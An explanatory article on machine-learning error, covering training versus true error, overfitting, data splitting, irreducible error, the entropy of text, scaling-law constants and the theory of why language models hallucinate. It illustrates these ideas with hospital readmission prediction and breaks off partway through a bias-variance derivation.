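# Overfitting, noisy labels and the limits of minimising training error in machine learning

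## Training error, true error and the aim of learning

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make software that recognises tumours or fraudulent payments, a programmer collects past cases with the answers attached and runs a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs come close to those answers. Although the procedure works by reducing error, its users seldom aim for zero error on the examples. Some outcomes cannot be predicted from the available information, a program that fits its examples too closely can do worse on new cases, and many of the attached answers are wrong. Large neural networks complicate the usual advice against fitting the examples too closely, because some of them fit every example, including those with wrong answers, and still predict well. The subject matters outside computer science because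 developers often cite a low error rate when they propose a learned system for work that doctors, judges or drivers now do.

### Predicting who will return to hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to predict at discharge whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. US regulators count any unplanned admission to an acute-care hospital in that period, whatever the cause, so if a heart-failure patient goes home and is then admitted after a fall, that counts as a readmission. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 3.8 million adults in the United States are readmitted this way each year, at an average cost of roughly $15,200. With a good forecast, the hospital could send a pharmacist or social worker to the patients at highest risk before they leave.

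Each past patient supplies one example, made up of an input x and a label y. The input is what the hospital knew at discharge (age, diagnoses, length of stay, blood tests). The label is the answer attached to that input, 1 if the patient returned within 30 days and 0 if not. A model is a rule h that takes any input x and returns an answer h(x). Training means searching a large family of such rules for one whose answers agree with the labels.

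Call the collection of past patients S and let m be their number. The training error of a model, which textbooks also call its empirical risk, is the share of those patients it gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of patients } i \text{ in } S \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{m}$$

With 1,000 patients and 80 wrong answers, the training error is 8%. But the hospital already knows what happened to those 1,000 people. It needs right answers about people it has yet to discharge, and for them the relevant quantity is the true error, the probability that the model is wrong about a new patient:

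$$L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Here D is the probability distribution over patients and their outcomes from which the cases are drawn. The hospital can compute the training error by counting mistakes, but it cannot compute the true error because nobody knows D.

Both formulas follow Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, who also state the underlying assumption that old and new cases come independently from the same source. They call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is a strong assumption for a hospital. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward or changes its discharge rules, next year's patients come from a different D, and low error on the old source may be a poor guide to error on the new one.

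The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A model that is wrong about 8% of past patients and would be wrong about 20% of new ones has a gap of 12 percentage points. True error is therefore the training error plus the gap, so the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that once training has made the training error small, only the gap remains a concern. Some writers use "generalisation error" to mean the true error, and others use it to mean the gap.

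A slight change to a model usually alters none of its answers, so counting mistakes is a poor guide for small adjustments during training. Most models therefore produce a probability first, and training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If a patient returns and the model had put the chance at 90%, the loss for that patient is about 0.11; if it had put the chance at 10%, the loss is about 2.3. Loss and training error usually fall together, but a model that already gets every past patient right can still lower its loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

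### A table that memorises

Zero training error is easy to reach. Let the hospital store every past patient in a table. When a patient's details match a stored record exactly, the program returns the stored label, and in every other case it returns 0, "will not come back":

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x = x_i \text{ for some past patient } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table makes no mistake on the past patients, unless two of them have identical records and different outcomes. Its answers about new patients do not depend on the records. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, use this construction to introduce overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that raises true error. In their example, a newcomer to a Pacific island learns to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness, and exactly half of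 all papayas are tasty. The memorising rule answers "tasty" only for the finite number of colour and softness readings already in the table. A new papaya almost never matches any of those readings exactly, so the rule rejects practically every tasty fruit and has a true error of 1/2, even though its training error is 0.

For the hospital, the table's true error depends on how many patients return. Ghosh and colleagues used 50,000 emergency-department encounters in New York State, and in 21.1% of them the patient came back to an emergency department within 30 days. If no new record matched an old one, the table would be wrong about the 21.1% of such patients who returned. If the program instead output 1 for every unfamiliar record, the table would still have a training error of zero, but it would be wrong about the other 78.9%. Training error therefore cannot distinguish the two tables. Sterkenburg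 and colleagues point out that, for any set of data, any number of rules fit it perfectly and disagree about everything else.

The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains in its chapter *Generalization* that when a model is flexible enough to fit any labels at all, low training error is not enough evidence to tell whether its true error is low or high. If a less flexible model could not have fitted arbitrary labels but still fits the real ones, it has found some pattern in them. The textbook compares this reasoning with Karl Popper's view that a theory compatible with every possible observation is not a scientific theory.

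A model can perform much better on its training data than on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients*, trained eight models on 609 patients with diabetes and heart failure, then tested them on 261 others from the same hospital. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not readmitted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network had the best score of the eight on the training patients, 0.990, and the worst on the others, 0.683. Logistic regression, an old statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.711 and 0.708. Only 32 of the 261 patients were readmitted, so the difference between 0.683 and 0.708 means little. The network's fall of 0.307 is too large to dismiss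 for that reason, and it could not be seen from the training score alone.

### Why developers split the data

Because the true error cannot be measured directly, developers estimate it. They set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and calculate the test error, which is the proportion of the set-aside examples the model gets wrong. This is a fair estimate because the model was fixed before it was tested on those examples, so the task is equivalent to estimating a proportion from a random sample. If the true error is 30%, a test on 10,000 patients will typically land within about half a percentage point of it, and a test on 261 patients within about three points.

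A training set and a test set would be enough for a developer who trained only one model. In practice, developers try many models, with many settings of each, and keep the one that does best. If they choose by the test error, it is no longer a fair estimate of the chosen model's true error. For example, if 20 models each have a true error of exactly 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, their scores on a test of 100 patients will still vary by luck, and the best will probably show an error of about 12 or 13%. A developer who reported that figure would be understating the model's true error.

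The usual remedy is to divide the data three ways:

- The training set fits the model.
- The validation set serves for comparing models and choosing settings, such as how long to train.
- The test set stays untouched until the choice is final.

The proportions vary. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* describes a split of 60, 20 and 20%, and says that without a split, models that merely "remember" the training data would be rewarded. Ghosh and colleagues kept 10,000 of their 50,000 encounters for the final test and did all their tuning on the other 40,000. When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation instead of a fixed validation set. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train five times, leaving out a different part each time, and average the errors on the parts left out.

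Wang and colleagues had no third set. They chose their final model, a combination of several algorithms, largely because it did well on the 261 held-out patients, and they calculated its reported AUC of 0.867 on the same patients. Choosing a model this way tends to inflate its score. The inflation may be small, but measuring it would require testing the model on new patients.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act writes the three-way division into law. It defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", validation data as data for tuning the rest of the learning process, partly to prevent overfitting, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Researchers have been less strict. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statistical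 theory prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but the field put them on the internet for everyone to reuse repeatedly.

### From the law of errors to loss

People studied error long before they fed it back into machines. *Loss*, Campolo's (2025) history of the idea, begins with astronomers who got different results when they measured the same quantity several times. Late in the sixteenth century, some of them began to take the average instead of picking the observation they trusted most. Around 1800, Adrien-Marie Legendre proposed choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors, and Carl Friedrich Gauss connected that method with the bell-shaped normal curve. Many nineteenth-century writers regarded the curve as a law of nature. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found it in crime figures and bodily measurements, and treated the average as a real type from which individuals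 deviate. Belief in the law faded as later scientists kept finding data that followed other curves.

For the astronomers, an error was the distance between a known measurement and an unknown true value. In Campolo's account, Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced an early neural network called the perceptron in 1958, redefined error as the difference between a machine's response and the one its trainer wants. Because the desired response is known in advance, the error can be calculated and used as a signal to correct the machine. Rosenblatt sketched a way to send corrections backwards from a network's output towards its input, and in the 1980s David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed this idea into backpropagation, a method that worked on a wide range of tasks. It calculates how the error would change if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly, moves every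 weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

Vladimir Vapnik later gave the practice a general theory. His principle of empirical risk minimisation is to choose, from a given family of models, the one with the lowest error on the training examples. The memorising table satisfies this principle perfectly.

Astronomers measured error against a star's actual position. Training measures it against the label, and pulls the model towards that label whether or not it is right. The word "loss" also came to mean less. Campolo traces its statistical use to Abraham Wald, who wrote about industrial production in 1939 and proposed expressing the importance of an error in money. Training error leaves out that weighting and counts a missed readmission and a needless phone call as one mistake each.

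### Three claims about error

Discussions of machine learning often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Zero training error is the wrong goal. The hospital wants low true error, and the memorising table shows that a model can reach zero error on the training examples without any gain on new patients. A model with zero training error may still be good, but not because its training error is zero.

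Some true error is unavoidable because the available inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two patients may leave hospital with identical records, and only one of them may fall on the stairs a week later. No rule that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly. This unavoidable part, called the irreducible error, depends on the inputs, so better records might lower it.

Whether a given error rate is acceptable in a given use depends on the consequences of the errors. To show that it is acceptable, the hospital would have to know what harm each kind of mistake does, who suffers it, and how well its staff do without the model.

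A model's mistakes are not tolerable merely because every model makes some and one that made none on its training data would be suspect. Even if the models of Ghosh and colleagues were the best that anyone could build from billing codes, and their errors were therefore unavoidable given those inputs, the hospital might still do well not to use them. One of them flagged about 71% of the patients who returned, but only 23% of the patients it flagged came back, against 21% of all patients. That may be good enough for deciding whom to telephone after discharge, but it would be a poor reason to deny a follow-up appointment to patients it did not flag, even though the error rate is the same in both uses.

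A model with a lower error rate is also not necessarily more useful. The eight models misclassified 29 to 56% of the test patients. The table that returns 0 for every unfamiliar record would misclassify only 21%, but it would never flag a new patient. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an error rate reflects at most the probability. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not show whether the models would improve clinical decisions, and say that finding out would take a randomised trial in hospital units.

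## Error that no model can remove

Even with records from unlimited past patients and time to try every possible rule, the hospital would make some wrong predictions, because some patients with identical records have different outcomes. The irreducible error is the share of predictions that are wrong when the model gives the best available answer for every record.

### The best possible guess

Let p(x) be the chance that a patient with record x returns within 30 days. If the model answers "will return" for that record, it is wrong about the patients who stay at home, a share of 1 − p(x). If it answers "will not return", it is wrong about the rest, a share of p(x). The better answer is the more common outcome, and its error is the smaller of the two shares. Averaging over all records gives the irreducible error:

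$$L^* = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \min\big(p(x),\; 1-p(x)\big)$$

Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain record return. A model that predicts "will not return" for all of them is wrong for 30% of them. A model that matches the return rate by predicting "will return" for a random 30% of these patients does worse. It raises a false alarm for 21% of them (30% of the 70% who stay at home) and misses another 21% (70% of the 30% who return), for a total error of 42%.

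Now the hospital adds a measurement, perhaps whether anyone at home can help with the patient's medicines, that splits these patients into equal halves. In one half 5% return and in the other 55%, so the overall rate is still 30%. The best prediction for the first half is still "will not return", which is wrong for 5% of them, but for the second half it is now "will return", which is wrong for 45%. The average error is 25%. The patients and their outcomes are the same, but the irreducible error has fallen by five percentage points because the hospital knows more at discharge.

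Irreducible error therefore depends on which inputs the model is given and is not fixed by nature. Adding an input can never raise this error, because a model can ignore it, but it may not lower the error either. If the two halves had return rates of 20% and 40%, the best prediction would be "will not return" for both, and the error would stay at 30%. The measurement would still help the hospital decide whom to telephone first, and this benefit would show up in the logarithmic loss, whose lowest achievable average would fall from 0.611 to 0.587.

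The definition also does not account for how hard it is to find or compute the best rule. Computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a short starting value. Anyone who knew both could predict every number, so the irreducible error given the starting value is zero, yet no practical model could learn the rule from examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and it excludes content like this that looks random to such an observer. The lowest error achievable in practice may therefore be well above L*.

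### Estimating the irreducible error

The hospital observes only whether each patient came back, not the probability p(x), so it has to estimate the irreducible error indirectly.

The most direct way to estimate irreducible error is to group patients with identical records and count the less common outcome in each group. This works when the groups are large, but small groups make the estimate too low. If the true return rate is 30% and each record belongs to only one patient, every group contains a single outcome and the estimate is zero. With two patients per record the method gives 21% on average, and with ten it gives about 29%. Detailed hospital records seldom repeat, so the hospital would have to merge similar ones, and it would then be estimating the irreducible error for less detailed inputs.

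The irreducible error can't exceed the true error of any model, so every model gives an upper limit on it. In the New York data that Ghosh and colleagues used, for instance, it is at most about 21.1%, the error of answering "no" for everyone. A better model would lower this limit. If many attempts fail to lower it, the inputs may contain no more information about the answer, or the developers may have had too few examples or chosen poor methods.

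A lower limit on the irreducible error, L*, is harder to get. One follows from a well-known result that Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 about the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. With unlimited data, the rule's error is at least L* and at most 2L*(1 − L*). In the example, the most similar past patient has the same record and a 30% chance of having returned, so copying that patient's outcome is equivalent to the random matching described above and is wrong 42% of the time. Someone who measured an error of 42% could conclude that the irreducible error is at least 30%. The proof relies on the nearest past case becoming almost identical to the new one as data accumulate. When records have hundreds of fields, even the nearest case may be quite different, and the limit is no longer reliable.

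A model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and still have error that an additional measurement would remove. A model that gives every patient in the example a 30% chance of returning is perfectly calibrated, even after the hospital finds the measurement that separates the 5% group from the 55% group. Wrong labels make it harder to tell how much error is removable, because a patient who was readmitted elsewhere may be recorded as having stayed at home.

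### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The largest public attempt to find the limits of prediction from a rich set of inputs used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15 from data collected between birth and age 9, and described the project in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

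The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables. The organisers released the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, used an eighth for a running leaderboard, and withheld the remaining three-eighths for a final test. Teams could use any method, and 160 submitted valid predictions.

The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a crude rule that predicts the training average for everyone. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the crude rule. The best submissions scored about 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error in predicting a child's grades (the root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller than the crude rule's.

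The organisers also fitted a simple model with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was 9. The best submissions could use thousands of variables and often relied on elaborate machine learning, but they did only slightly better. For each outcome, even the two submissions that differed most had predictions closer to each other than the best submission's predictions were to the actual outcomes.

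The agreement among 160 teams suggests that they had learned nearly all they could from the data, but it doesn't prove that they had reached the irreducible error. Every team trained its models on the same 2,121 families, with about six times as many variables as families. In a sample of that size, all the teams could easily have missed a real pattern involving many variables.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) took up this problem in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. For a numerical outcome such as grades, the average squared error of a model f splits into two parts:

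$$\text{average of } (y - f(x))^2 = \text{average variance of } y \text{ given } x \;+\; \text{average of } (f(x) - \bar{y}(x))^2$$

Here ȳ(x) is the true average outcome of families with inputs x. The first term is the irreducible error for squared loss, since it comes from differences among families that look identical in the data. Lundberg and colleagues call the second term learning error. It arises because researchers must estimate ȳ(x) from a limited number of families, and more data or better methods could reduce it.

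To find the sources of irreducible error, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study, chosen partly using the challenge's results. They distinguish three sources. Some causes, such as an event in the family when the child was 12, had not yet happened when the survey took its last measurements at age 9, so no survey at that age could have recorded them. Other causes existed but the survey never asked about them, and it measured others badly. A new survey could address these last two sources, at a cost.

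The interviews make a large irreducible error plausible but don't measure it. People can nearly always explain afterwards why a child did better or worse at school than expected, and 40 accounts can't show how much of the squared error each cause produced. An eviction model with an R² of 0.05 gives a social worker little to go on, whether the data lacked the information needed for better predictions or 160 teams failed to find it. The distinction matters more when deciding whether to pay for data on more families, better questions or new methods.

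### The entropy of text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar irreducible error. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The label is the token that actually comes next. A writer might follow "The patient was discharged on" with "Monday", "Tuesday" or "antibiotics", and no model can reliably predict which from those five words alone.

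Counting wrong guesses is a crude measure when there are tens of thousands of possible tokens, so developers use the logarithmic loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The developer does the same for every token and averages the results. Researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of the average gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

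A model's loss also measures how well it can compress text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that anyone with the same model needs at least −log₂ q bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability q. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 needs ten. A model with lower loss can therefore be used to store the same text in less space.

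Suppose that, after a given stretch of text, the next token really is t with probability p(t), and the model gives it probability q(t). The model's average loss at that point separates exactly into two terms:

$$-\sum_t p(t)\ln q(t) \;=\; -\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t) \;+\; \sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends only on the true probabilities of the possible continuations. The second is the model's shortfall, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The hospital example works the same way, with two outcomes instead of thousands of tokens. For patients with a 30% chance of returning, a model that predicts 30% has an average loss of 0.611, all of it entropy. A model that predicts 10% has a loss of 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is its shortfall.

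As with the patients, the entropy depends on what information the predictor has. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries about 4 bits for someone who knows only how common each letter is, and between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for someone who can read the preceding 100 letters. A model given a whole document as context therefore has a lower minimum possible loss than one given a single paragraph.

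Nobody can calculate the entropy of text directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind estimated it by extrapolation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they went on to build:

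$$L(N,T) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of adjustable weights in the model and T is the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the two fractions shrink to zero, leaving a loss of 1.69. Under the formula's assumptions, this constant is the entropy per token of the text.

The estimate didn't hold up well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from one of the original paper's charts, refitted the same formula and got a constant of about 1.82. They also found the original margins of error implausibly narrow, since margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The choice of constant affects how much room for improvement appears to remain. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training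 tokens, the first formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is shortfall. The second gives a similar loss, 1.97, but a shortfall of only 0.16. The two fits differ mainly in their estimates of the limit, which lies far outside the range of the experiments.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show about a limit

Companies then kept the losses of their best models secret for several years. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a series of these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and to agree on levels that none will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

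The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, all measured on the same held-out collection of OpenAI's own program code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. These log-perplexities are below the Chinchilla constant of 1.69 but don't contradict it, because the Chinchilla runs used mostly ordinary prose, program code is more repetitive, and the models divide text into tokens differently.

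In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The later fall in loss shows that the nearly flat line seen in late 2025 was not a loss approaching the entropy of the code, provided that the measurements are comparable. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. This would explain both the flat stretch and the fall. gw doesn't claim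 to know that it is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the flat stretch was caused by problems at one company and had nothing to do with the predictability of code.

The measurements are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. A model that splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so averages per token are not comparable without a correction. The blog also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the held-out collection is small. The blog's author doubts that Ord is right. A change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort the slow period, but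 would not by itself explain a steep fall two years later.

If the measurements are sound, the entropy of this code can't be much more than 0.76 per token, because a model has reached that loss. The measurements set no lower limit above zero. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in just under five years, which could happen only if OpenAI's code were completely predictable, so the fall has to slow down at some point. Pachocki acknowledges, according to KIberblick, that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that close to the limit small improvements would correspond to large jumps. For example, if the entropy were 0.70, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.73 would remove half of what the model still had to learn, but if the entropy were 0.30, the same fall would remove less than 7%.

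Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of date. This would help separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, and it is closer to the kind of evidence used to estimate the Chinchilla constant.

A limit on loss would not limit what models can do, either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own falling loss curve, and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The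 companies measure loss on different data, so the two curves can't be combined into a single estimate of the entropy of text.

### Facts that appear only once

Most of the entropy of text comes from the many good ways to finish a sentence, and a model that gives each of them some probability is not making a mistake. Loss is therefore a poor measure of how often a model states something false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study plausible but false statements by language models, usually called hallucinations. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

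Their main result connects producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the source of the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability greater than 1/|𝓔|, where |𝓔| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If m is the share of statements it misclassifies and |𝓥| is the number of valid statements, then

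$$\text{rate of false output} \;\geq\; 2m - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The proof starts from the test being half valid and half false. This means that 2m is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects, weighted by how often the source produces them. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|𝓔|, so the first part of 2m, the share of errors accepted, is smaller than the total probability the model gives to those errors.

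For the second part, let δ be the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source give to accepted statements. Their totals for rejected statements then also differ by δ. The source gives no probability to errors, so its total for rejected statements is the weighted share of valid statements that the model rejects. In the model's total, rejected valid statements account for at most |𝓥|/|𝓔|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|𝓔|, and the rest comes from rejected errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

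A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to produce it because a model that gave one of the two groups too little total probability could lower its loss by shifting probability to that group. For birthdays, |𝓥|/|𝓔| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of the examples in such a test will therefore produce false statements at least about 20% of the time.

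Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. The number of facts that appear there exactly once helps to estimate how many are missing. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one mention at random would then have a 20% chance of removing that birthday from the collection entirely. The next mention from the same source has about the same chance of giving a birthday that isn't already in the collection. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, and the estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen, and since it can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. Kalai and colleagues conclude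 that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts overall.

This error comes from what the training text leaves out, and one more document, or a search at the time of the question, could remove it. It is not irreducible in the sense of the formula for yes/no predictions, because a person's birthday is a settled fact and a model whose probabilities matched the source of the text perfectly would never state a false one. Some false answers don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, and the question contains everything needed to find it.

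An uncalibrated model could also avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues mention one that reproduces random documents from its training text and another that answers "I don't know" to everything. Neither states anything false if the training text is free of errors. Both are bad models of language, and the first resembles the hospital's memorising table.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask what calibration contributes to the result. They work with an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), in which the training text is a sample of n statements from a source and anything the source would never produce counts as false. One of the earlier results states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

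$$\text{rate of false output} \;\geq\; \text{missing mass} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{K(n+1)}{\eta\,|U|}$$

where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements absent from the training text. The last term grows with n. Once n is large enough the right-hand side is negative, and the inequality no longer excludes a model that makes no errors. This left open the possibility that enough training text would put an end to hallucination. Kalai and Vempala could close that gap only with an extra assumption about how probable unseen statements are.

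Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on n without the extra assumption. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. A calibrated model must innovate if the missing mass is substantial. Any model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can avoid hallucination by never innovating, because the theory treats everything in the training text as true. Neither more text nor giving up calibration can therefore eliminate false statements from a model that continues to say new things.

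Like the earlier theory, the result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can classify 4,817 + 2,356 = 7,173 as true even if that sum was not in its training data. The theory explains errors about arbitrary facts, but it doesn't show that every new statement by a language model carries the same risk.

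### Why grading rewards a guess

A model can answer a question when it has good grounds and otherwise respond "I don't know". This is called abstention, and it avoids errors about unseen facts, such as a person's birthday, without any new information. Developers could train models to abstain after pretraining, when they already train them further, partly to reduce false statements.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines to answer has none. Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A indicates when it is uncertain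 and never states a falsehood, and model B always guesses. Model B scores higher because some of its guesses are right and the wrong ones lose no points. A developer who selects models by such scores will therefore keep B, even though it makes many false statements and A makes none.

Special tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues think adding more will achieve little while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose changing the scoring of the existing benchmarks and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability c can expect c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. Guessing a stranger's birthday would then lose almost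 three points on average, so "I don't know" would score better.

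## How fitting the training data too closely raises error

Most models have a true error well above the irreducible error, partly because of overfitting. A flexible model fits both the real patterns in its training sample and the sample's chance features.

### A curve that fits better and predicts worse

In *Overfitting*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Abu-Mostafa (2012) demonstrates the effect by fitting curves to points. In the first experiment, the true curve is a tenth-order polynomial, which has eleven coefficients and can change direction up to nine times. The training data are points on this curve with random noise added. He fits a second-order polynomial (a parabola, with three coefficients) and a tenth-order polynomial to these points, choosing the coefficients of each to minimise the average squared distance to the points. The second experiment uses a fiftieth-order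 polynomial as the true curve and adds no noise.

| Training points | Error measured on | 2nd-order fit | 10th-order fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th-order curve with noise | training points | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| | new points | 0.127 | 9.00 |
| 50th-order curve without noise | training points | 0.029 | 0.00001 |
| | new points | 0.120 | 7,680 |

These errors are average squared distances, so they can be greater than 1. On the noisy points, the tenth-order curve has about a third less training error than the parabola but about 70 times as much test error.

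Abu-Mostafa describes the noisy case as a contest between two learners who both know that the true curve is tenth-order. One fits a tenth-order curve to match the truth. The other fits a parabola, which can't match it, but predicts far better. There are too few points for the first learner to estimate eleven coefficients reliably, even knowing the correct form of the curve.

The data in the second experiment had no random noise, so random noise can't explain the result. A tenth-order curve can't follow all the bends of a fiftieth-order one, but it can pass very close to a few points on it by swinging wildly elsewhere. Abu-Mostafa calls the part of the true function that a family of models can't represent "deterministic noise". Unlike random noise, it stays the same when a measurement is repeated at the same point, and it would shrink if the family were richer. For example, if hospital readmission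 depended on a complicated interaction of six conditions, the effect of that interaction would look like chance when analysed with a model that can only add up risk factors.

Abu-Mostafa also repeated the comparison while varying the amount of noise, the complexity of the true curve and the number of points. The tenth-order fit did worse relative to the parabola as the noise or the curve's complexity increased, and better as the number of points increased. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 30 Overfit*, uses the same experiments and attributes overfitting to these three factors together. Whether a model is too complex therefore depends on the amount of data and noise.

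### Noise, bias and variance

For squared error, a short calculation separates the sources of a model's error. Suppose that a measurement at x is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true curve and ε is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A training sample S produces a fitted curve g_S, and another sample would have produced a different one. Let ḡ(x) be the average prediction at x over all the samples that might have been drawn. The error on a new measurement is then

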